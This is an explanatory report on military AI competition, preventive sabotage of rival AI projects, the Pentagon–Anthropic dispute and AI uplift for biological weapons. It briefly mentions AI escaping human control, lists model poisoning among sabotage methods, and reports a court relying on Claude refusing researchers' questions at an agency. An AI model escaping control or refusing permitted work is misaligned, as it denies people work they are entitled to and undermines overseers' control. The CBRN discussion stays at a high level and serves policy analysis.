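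These plans show haste, but Wallace's definition also requires rivalry to be the cause, and American industry has its own reasons to want the plans. In the same speech, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, which will identify gaps in what the armed forces can do. Its leaders include Elon Musk of SpaceX and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Companies like theirs could profit from filling the gaps they find.

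### China, Russia and Ukraine

There is much less evidence about China. Researchers have found thousands of Chinese military requests for AI projects, and a parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft and submarines. Neither source gives total spending, because the requests list what the military wants and the government chose what to display at the parade. China's announced defence budget grew by 7.2% in 2025, above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for an arms race. The published figure leaves out some military spending and does not separate AI from the rest.

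CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues that an AI race can be measured in so many ways, from research spending to deployed systems, that carefully chosen measures can support almost any conclusion. Its own review gives mixed results but suggests that the United States leads.

Russia and Ukraine are competing while at war. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. But Scharre told Rodriguez in an interview that most of the drones at the front were remotely controlled and did not coordinate with one another. Two countries at war would raise spending and adapt their weapons quickly whatever the technology, so the war is weak evidence about whether AI starts arms races in peacetime. It does give other countries a reason to buy drones, and Hegseth cited it when he announced the new command.

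The term "arms race" fits American drone spending fairly well, if Congress provides the money. It fits US-Chinese competition in AI less well, because China's military AI budget is largely unknown.

### Richardson's model

Whether a competition is stable is a different question from how much the rivals spend. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who also pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, proposed a simple model of this. If x and y are two countries' stocks of arms, then each year

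change in x = ky − ax + g

change in y = kx − ay + g

Here k is how strongly each side responds to the other's arms, a is how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it, and g is a fixed grievance that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. If the two sides are equal, they stop adding arms when each has g / (a − k). The table uses a = 0.8 and g = 3.

| Response to the rival (k) | Where each side's arms settle |
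|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 30 |
| 0.8 or more | They never settle |

Raising k from 0.5 to 0.7 triples the final stock of arms, although neither side has become more hostile. If k is above 0.8, each side's reaction to the other outweighs the restraining effect of cost, and arms grow faster every year.

A single big increase can't show which kind of competition is under way. Suppose both sides have settled at 10 and k then rises to 0.7. Each side adds 2 units in the first year, 1.8 in the second and 1.6 in the third, and eventually levels off at 30. If k rises to 0.9 instead, each side adds 4, then 4.4, then 4.8, and never stops. Yearly additions that keep getting larger are therefore the warning sign. The American request for 2027 is one very large addition, so it is too early to tell which pattern it belongs to.

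One side can stabilise the competition by reacting less. If k is 0.9 for one country and 0.5 for its rival, the first country's arms settle at about 27 and the rival's at about 21. The restrained country ends up weaker, so its government might not accept this.

In the model, governments follow a formula. Real governments run out of money, change leaders or negotiate, so no arms race continues forever. The model is more useful for asking which features of a technology would make rivals react more strongly.

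### How AI could strengthen the reaction

The most plausible reason an AI arms race would be unstable is that outsiders can't count AI capabilities. Governments can count a rival's ships and tanks, but Scharre points out that it is very hard to know whose software for controlling a drone swarm is better without a fight. A cautious planner will therefore assume the worst. If planners always prepare for twice the arms they can see, they treat a rival's 10 units as 20. This has the same effect as doubling k, the strength of their response to the rival's arms, from 0.5 to 1, which makes the competition unstable.

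The effect of the suspicion depends on whether it grows with the rival's arms. If planners always add 3 hidden units to their estimate, however strong the rival is, g rises only from 3 to 4.5, and arms settle at 15 instead of 10. Secrecy about one programme may therefore be tolerable, but a technology that makes every visible system look stronger than it is could keep both sides building.

Speed could also raise k. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". A country that fears being too slow may automate because its rival has, whether or not automation gives better decisions. Software is also cheap to copy, so cost restrains arms less, which lowers a. If a falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while k stays at 0.5, arms settle at 30, the same level as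 when k rises to 0.7 and a stays at 0.8.

Other features of AI could lower k. AI needs large data centres and advanced chips, which are easier to count than algorithms. AI may also make preparations for war easier to see. Scharre thinks drones have helped keep the front lines in Ukraine static because soldiers can't gather for an attack without being spotted. A government confident that it would notice an attack coming has less reason to match every new weapon. It is plausible that AI raises k, but nobody seems to have measured the effect yet.

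### Racing to the precipice

Richardson's model is about how many weapons countries build, while *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how careful teams are when they race to build a very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, then chooses how much effort to put into safety. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose 30% of full safety, there is a 70% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

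A team gets the most from winning safely and nothing from a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets something in between, and gets less the more it dislikes the rival. Greater hostility therefore leads teams to take fewer safety precautions, and so does a larger number of teams.

Surprisingly, knowing more can make the race more dangerous. The table shows results calculated from the model's rules for two teams, each of which would find the other's victory as bad as a disaster. Capability ranges from 0 to 2, and safety from 0 to 1.

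| What the teams know | Safety the winner chooses | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | Full safety | 0% |
| Their own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | As much as its lead, up to full safety | 42% |

If the teams know nothing, a small cut in safety isn't worth the risk, because the gap between them is probably too big for it to change who wins. But if both know that one team is ahead by 0.2, the leader can't raise its safety level above 0.2 without letting its rival overtake, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Teams that discover a wide gap can be more careful, but a leader can't be more than fully safe, so the wide gaps don't make up for the narrow ones. Adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 33% even when the teams know nothing.

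But when the teams dislike each other less, openness about capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own. The model also leaves out the kind of openness that would be most reassuring, because teams can't check how careful their rivals are being.

Its assumptions are easier to defend for a race to build an all-powerful AI than for military AI in general. An army that is second to adopt a targeting system can still buy one a year later. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers even in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at all mental work. If winning would not bring such dominance, competitors have less reason to take risks with safety.

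Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object to the common view that racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. In their illustration of that view, both countries get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0. If any racing also creates a danger that takes 1.5 from both countries, racing alone is worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Each country would then hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. It would still race if it were certain that its rival would, so it matters a lot whether that certainty is justified. Racing also makes the rival more likely to race. They do not believe that countries are in a race to AGI yet.

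The assumption that safety slows development is also too simple for weapons, because an unreliable weapon may lose a battle or kill its own side. Armed forces want equipment they can trust and control, but they have skipped safety tests before. Four crashes during the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, killed 30 service members. Scharre recounts that the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 of them. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Nobody was racing to build a rival Osprey, so this kind of failure can happen without an arms race, though a race would add to the time pressure.

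### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude shows how the pressure can reach a supplier. Hegseth's January strategy called for AI contracts to include "any lawful use" terms within 180 days. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the talks broke down. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government keep its products out of military contracts.

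The Pentagon says that a company's terms should not restrict lawful operations, and that people could die if a model refused during an operation. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, as saying on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk. He claimed that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two in most accounts of the dispute.

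Anthropic says the government is using a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers to punish it for speaking publicly about AI safety. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations support Anthropic's case. They argue that no company can promise safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist companies for any safeguard it dislikes.

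The courts have split because Hegseth used two different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority also thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

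The second designation remains in force. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

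Another company can now win military work by accepting terms that Anthropic rejected, which resembles the pressure in the precipice model. But the resemblance is only partial, because Anthropic's limits concern what the military may do with a model more than how carefully anyone builds it. The pressure also came from a customer that believes it is in a race, and no public evidence shows that a particular Chinese advance prompted that pressure.

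Anthropic has also withstood the penalty so far. It says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest stock-market listing ever, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The exclusion has hurt the Pentagon too, which used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed and remains interested in Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber skills. A smaller company with few other customers would find it much harder to refuse the Pentagon.

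### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace's 1979 study is the main evidence that arms races lead to war. He looked at 99 serious disputes involving major powers since 1816. Of the 28 between countries in an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

The difference is enormous, but critics found problems with it. Wallace counted each pair of opponents separately, so the two world wars supplied many of the 23 cases. When Paul Diehl counted differently in 1983, he found that only a quarter of disputes that followed a build-up on both sides led to war, and that about three-quarters of the wars had no such build-up before them. Arms races could also precede wars without causing them, because governments that expect a war arm for it. The largest arms race, between the United States and the Soviet Union, did not end in a war between them.

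The American political scientist Charles Glaser asks the more useful question of whether arming was a sensible response to the country's situation. As Scharre summarises him, a state may be right to arm even if it knows its rival will respond, for example because it would otherwise be too weak to deter an attack. At other times it would be safer if it held back or negotiated. The danger comes from arming when restraint would have worked better, and from building weapons that favour the attacker. By this standard, drones that protect a coast are very different from software for finding another country's nuclear missiles, although both would count as AI spending.

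Autonomous weapons might make war more likely even without an arms race. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that these weapons make it politically easier to go to war. Fear of soldiers' deaths restrains governments, especially elected ones. If machines do more of the fighting, leaders may start more small conflicts, and some of these could escalate.

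Suppose a government values a disputed island at 30 but expects losses of 50 from taking it, including 30 in political damage from its own casualties. It leaves the island alone. If machines reduce the political damage from casualties to 5, the total losses fall to 25 and the attack looks worthwhile. The government would be attacking because war had become less damaging to it, which is neither preemption nor prevention.

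The argument is strongest when a powerful country attacks one that can't strike back at the attacker's people. It is weaker between equally powerful countries, because the defender also has machines and can use them to make an invasion more expensive. Ukraine used drone boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Soldiers also remain at risk when machines are used, since Iran has continued to strike American troops in the region.

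A state may also be less likely to retaliate for the loss of a machine than for the loss of a pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

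## Would a state attack a rival's AI project before it succeeds?

If a country's leaders believe a rival is about to build an AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else, they have a reason to attack the project while they still can. Such an attack would be preventive rather than preemptive, because the rival is not about to strike. Secret cyber sabotage is plausible. A missile strike on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres looks unlikely for now, because it would risk nuclear war and few leaders seem convinced that AI will bring such dominance. The danger would grow if more leaders became convinced.

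### The commitment problem

War is costly, so a rising country and a declining one should usually both prefer a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why they may fail to reach one. The rising country can promise to treat its rival well later, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise. This commitment problem can cause a war even if both sides understand the situation perfectly and neither fears a surprise attack.

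Suppose two countries share something that is worth 1 each year, and the winner of a war would keep all of it for ever. The declining country would win with probability p, would lose c each year to the damage of war, and values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. War now is worth

(p − c) / (1 − 0.9).

If p is 0.6 and c is 0.1, that comes to 5.

Suppose the rival's AI project will cut the declining country's chance of winning to 0.2 next year. This year, the rival can offer at most everything, which is worth 1. After that, it only has to offer what the weakened country could get by fighting, which is (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 1, or 0.9 at today's value. The best peaceful deal is therefore worth 1.9, which is less than the declining country would get by fighting now, so it fights. If its chance of winning fell only to 0.55, the deal would be worth 5.05 and it would accept.

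The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the chance fell from 0.6 to 0.2 over six years, by five to eight percentage points a year, the rival could always offer enough to avoid war. This is why some strategists worry about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI in a self-reinforcing cycle. A slower path would give states time to adapt, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

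Nobody can be sure that a rival's AI project will succeed. In the next table, success would cut the declining country's chance of winning to 0.2, while failure would leave it at 0.6.

| Yearly cost of war | Value of war now | Chance of success above which the country fights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 26% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 44% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 or less | It never fights |

When a war would do little harm to the countries fighting it, a project that will probably fail is still worth fighting over. Nuclear-armed states are closer to the bottom row, because a nuclear war could harm each of them more than losing whatever they were arguing about. But in the model, the country can only choose between a peaceful deal and all-out war, and sabotage might stop the project with much less harm than a war would cause.

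### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep rival states in check. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They expect that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. They think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

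*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that such a system may be the default. It describes escalation from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains, and adds that the threat alone might make countries police themselves. The table lists spying first because an attacker has to know what to sabotage. The last column is a judgement about each method.

| Step | What the attacker does | Main drawback |
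|---|---|---|
| Spying | Learns what the project is doing and how far it has got | Stops nothing by itself |
| Cyberattack | Damages or shuts down computers | The victim can repair them and improve its defences |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with the AI or its training so that it fails | The victim may put a faulty AI into use without noticing |
| Strike on data centres | Destroys buildings and chips | It is an open act of war |
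| Attack on chip supply | Cuts off new chips | It leaves the chips already in use |

MAIM needs both sides' AI projects to remain vulnerable to attack, whereas nuclear deterrence is stable when both sides' weapons can survive one. Each government would try to protect its own project while keeping the ability to sabotage the other's. If one started moving its computers underground, its rival would have to decide whether to attack before the work was finished.

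A state would also have to be able to avoid the threatened attack by holding back. If rivals sabotage ordinary AI companies anyway, its government gains nothing from restraint.

A state might sabotage a rival's AI project because it fears that the rival will succeed or that the rival's AI will escape human control. The commitment problem explains only the first fear, because in the second case the rival may sincerely promise that its AI will be safe and be wrong. Convincing evidence that the AI was under control would remove the second fear but could strengthen the first, because a reliable AI would be more useful to the rival's armed forces.

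### Knowing when to act

A government planning to stop a rival at the last moment has to recognise that moment. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) warns that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may not arrive as a single event that outsiders can observe. Tests of AI systems are also imprecise, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so two governments could disagree about how far ahead one of them is. Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, add in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that countries would try to keep any decisive breakthrough secret. They argue that a lack of public news about such discoveries should not reassure anyone.

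Suppose a rival's AI needs three months to go from the first clear signs of runaway progress to a decisive lead. If spies take two months to confirm the signs and leaders take two more to decide and prepare, the attack comes a month too late. Leaders who know this will be tempted to act on weaker evidence, which makes them more likely to attack a project that would have failed anyway.

A supporter of MAIM can reply that large data centres are hard to hide and that spies can follow chip shipments or power line construction. CNAS recommends tracking these inputs along with the performance of the most advanced systems. That would help a government work out who could build a very powerful AI, but it would be less useful for working out who was trying to, because a data centre can serve ordinary customers one week and train a new model the next.

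Sabotage that takes few resources and is easy to deny also requires less certainty about the danger than bombing does. This makes MAIM more workable, but it means states might often sabotage projects that posed no great danger.

### What an attack could achieve

An AI project is in one respect an easier target than a nuclear arsenal, because an attacker can stop it without destroying all of it. Suppose a project uses ten data centres and needs at least four to continue, and an attack has a 90% chance of destroying each one. If the results are independent, the attacker has about a 99% chance of leaving fewer than four. With the same odds against each of ten nuclear missiles, the attacker would have only about a 35% chance of destroying them all.

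But the project could recover. Its owner could replace the chips and might have hidden copies of the AI elsewhere, and its researchers would remember what they had learned. Rendall and colleagues think cyberattacks might not work. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make a project much easier to scatter and hide. An attack would therefore only delay the threat. It might also persuade the victim to rebuild in secret, with more government money and less concern for safety.

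Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, thinks that cyberattacks on AGI systems "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Past hacking partly supports him, but most of it was spying or limited disruption. A government that believed its future depended on an AI project might react very differently to losing it.

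A crisis could also start if a government wrongly blamed its rival for sabotage. Computers fail and training runs go wrong for ordinary reasons, but a government that expected sabotage might suspect its rival. A third country might also attack both projects, hoping each side would blame the other. Generous and colleagues list being unable to identify an attacker with confidence among the ways deterrence could fail, since an attacker who expects to remain unidentified has less reason to hold back.

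Bombing would be far more dangerous. Israel could destroy the Osirak reactor in 1981 without fear of nuclear retaliation, but the United States and China, the leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if it could see the rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion.

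Taiwan makes the problem worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. If both governments thought those chips would decide the AI race, a crisis over the island would be more likely to become a war.

### Is there a decisive advantage to prevent?

The case for attacking a rival's AI project depends on success letting the rival dominate others. Lawfare, an American national security site, argues that even before computers, new weapons spread quickly to other countries able to make them, and that AI will spread faster because digital technology is easy to copy. CNAS argues that AGI brings no power by itself, because a country would have to use it to produce wealth or weapons at a reasonable cost, and this might not always work.

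Fearon doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence. As Rendall and colleagues summarise his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that defenders could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the country that came second in the AI race could still retaliate and would have much less to fear from losing.

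Generous and colleagues are more worried, because AI could speed up research while weapons remain slow to build. The United States began building its first *Columbia*-class submarine in 2020 and is due to finish it in 2031. An adversary might find a way to defeat such a system faster than the navy could modify it. But Generous and colleagues think that constantly innovating and keeping many different kinds of weapon ready could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, though they accept that this might set off a destabilising arms race.

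The sceptics have the better case for the next few years, at least between countries with large nuclear forces. But leaders' false belief that AI will bring dominance could cause a preventive attack as easily as a true belief could.

Stealing a rival's AI would be a less dangerous response than bombing it. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or copy AGI technology if China gets it first. A country that expects to catch up this way has less reason to fight. Weak security at AI companies could therefore reduce the pressure for preventive war, although it would also help criminals and terrorists obtain the technology.

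### Preserving a monopoly

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that make preventive war more likely and apply them to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios for an attack. It concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

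This may seem surprising, since the state without AGI appears to be in greater danger. One possible reason comes from the commitment model. Suppose either country would lose 0.45 a year from war.

| Situation | Chance of winning now | Chance of winning next year | War now | Best peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is about to get AGI first | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Country has AGI and rival is about to catch up | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.45 |

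Both countries face a 40-point fall, but only the one that already has AGI would attack, because it is much more likely to win. It would also know from experience what AGI could do, while the other would be acting on a prediction.

A real government would make this choice only if its AGI gave it a large military advantage within a short time. Scharre estimates an American lead of six to 12 months, which would leave the armed forces little time to turn the technology into better weapons. The cost of war would also be far above 0.45 if the rival's nuclear forces survived.

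According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a vague and distant danger. At present it probably discourages them, because a president would find it hard to justify a war over a technology that many advisers dismissed as science fiction.

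In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. The risk of war rises if leaders believe in powerful AI, so explaining the technology to them could make an attack more likely. Clark doesn't think it's obvious what advisers should do. Keeping leaders uninformed seems worse, since they would probably discover the danger during a crisis, when they would have the least time to check whether it was real.

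### Reducing the temptation

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence would risk losing the race, provoking a war, or losing control of the AI it built. They use this to criticise a plan by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to build a healthy lead over China, use some of that lead to work on safety, and then negotiate from strength. The plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States had finished. It also makes the commitment problem worse, because a country that announces it will use its future strength to impose terms gives its rival a reason to fight now.

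They propose instead that the United States put more effort into AI safety, alone and with China, and avoid provoking a race. They think cooperation on safety research might succeed even if other agreements fail. This cooperation would give whoever reached superintelligence first a better chance of controlling it, but would not reassure a country that feared a rival's well-controlled AI.

Other proposals try to reduce how much a country would lose by coming second. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects MAIM's threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to be able to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. That would require a sturdier AI industry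 and better ways to counter an enemy's new weapons. In the model, this makes p fall less when a rival succeeds. Unlike MAIM, the strategy doesn't require anyone to identify the right moment to attack. It could still alarm a rival, because measures against an enemy's AI weapons may look like preparations to fight.

### What governments have said and done

American politicians often talk as if AI will settle the contest with China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues find much less evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence. CNAS found that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley.

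Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly threatened to attack the other's AI projects. The CNAS report, published in late August 2026, attracted attention for discussing the bombing of Chinese data centres, but press accounts made it sound more supportive of bombing than it was. Stokes called such an attack the most dangerous option, and the report recommended an exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. China could hold the same exercise about American data centres.

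*Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted CNAS's close ties to the US government. It warned that any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could become targets once others labelled them a strategic threat. The editorial did not say how the Chinese government would respond to an attack, but it shows that a rival's state media can treat a think tank's proposal as evidence of hostile intent.

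Iran hit Amazon data centres with missiles during its conflict with the United States, and TechRadar reports that this knocked some American military capabilities offline. The strikes are a precedent for treating data centres as military targets, but the war had already begun, and Iran was not trying to stop anyone from developing AGI.

American trade policy is perhaps the best evidence that Washington does not yet see the race the way MAIM describes it. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which slows a rival's progress without attacking it. But it has repeatedly loosened those rules, and now allows Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought China was close to a decisive advantage would have little reason to allow those sales.

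## Does AI make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons easier to build?

AI has made the knowledge behind biological weapons easier to get, but no public experiment has shown that it enables a beginner to make one. The best laboratory trial found little benefit, although it used models from mid-2025, which made mistakes that newer ones avoid. There is much less evidence about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The material for a nuclear weapon is so hard to get that better instructions probably matter little. Experts and governments may gain more from AI than beginners do, but most public research is about beginners.

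### Novices, experts and states

"Uplift" means how much more a person or group can do with AI than with the tools they had before. For a beginner, that tool is usually a search engine, so a chatbot that only repeats a web page provides no uplift. A state laboratory already has trained scientists, so AI provides uplift there only if it improves on what they can already do.

A big improvement for novices may matter less than a small one for experts. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of building a working weapon, and ten experts each have a 1 in 100 chance. On average, the novices would build 0.01 weapons and the experts 0.1. Making the novices ten times as likely to succeed would add 0.09 weapons, while doubling the experts' chances would add 0.1. These numbers are invented, and the balance would shift if many more novices wanted to try.

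Biological attacks have been very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says this is partly because people who want to commit mass murder seldom have the skill and resources to do it with a pathogen. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that AI will give that skill to people who already have the motive.

Restricting information and materials may stop a lone attacker, according to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), but it will mostly fail against a state, which others have to deter instead.

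### What a weapons effort requires

AI can't help equally with every stage of a weapons effort. The stages in the table are simplified from Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The other two columns are judgements.

| Stage | What AI could provide | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Most of the background knowledge | Money and time |
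| Getting materials | Knowledge of what is needed | Access to things that are scarce, guarded or licensed |
| Production | Instructions and help with mistakes | Equipment and practice |
| Making a usable weapon | Engineering advice | Tests, which are hard to hide |
| Delivery | Help with planning | Somebody to carry it out without being caught |

Modest help with every stage of an attack can be more dangerous than excellent help with one. An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chance of success is roughly the chances at each stage multiplied together. Suppose these are 50% for planning, 10% for materials, 10% for production, and 20% for making and delivering the weapon. The overall chance is then 1 in 1,000. Perfect planning advice would only double it, to 1 in 500, because planning was already the most likely stage to succeed. Advice that made each of the four stages 1.5 times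 as likely to succeed would raise it to about 1 in 200.

### The laboratory trial

Most research on uplift has tested what people can write down, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what they could do in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that represented the work of producing a virus. They worked alone, in a safe laboratory and without dangerous material. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off.

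Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The trial was also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, a trial this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is fairly good evidence that these models did not make the work easy, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that they made no difference.

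Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The people with AI also tended to get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step.

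Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory work is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think less of it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

A real attacker would face difficulties that the trial left out. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and split the work into separate tasks that nobody had to join together. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use better models. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case for newer AI.

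### Was it the hands or the advice?

Many people took the result as proof that the real barrier is "tacit knowledge", practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to put into words. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and came to a different conclusion in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They work with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and RAND.

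They looked closely at one task in which people had to choose the right components and approach before doing any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded, which suggested that practical skill was the main problem. But many of the 56 had asked for several components and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 used a combination that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%, about twice the earlier figure.

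So bad advice caused a good part of the failure. Sixty people in the AI group asked for materials. If all of them had made the right choices and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That is probably an upper limit, since people who chose well may also have had better manual skills. It would also double success at only one task in the sequence.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is the best reason to expect a new trial to find more uplift, but a model that answers correctly in a test may not get a beginner through eight weeks of work.

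Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't rely on inexperience to protect them. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the group without AI succeeded at one task the researchers had expected to be hard. But only five of that group's 76 members finished all three core tasks, even with the equipment and materials provided, so inexperience seems to stop most people. It is much less certain that inexperience would stop a patient person who kept practising.

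### Tests of expert knowledge

Models do far better on written tests. The best known, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about why experiments went wrong and how to fix them, and it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The table combines scores from *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times) and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

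| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22% |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 28% |
| Leading 2026 models alone | 55–61% |

Novices with AI beat the experts, but they did worse than the newest models working alone. Zhang and colleagues found that the models available at the time also outperformed novices with AI on most of their tests, which suggests that people often failed to use the models to their full ability.

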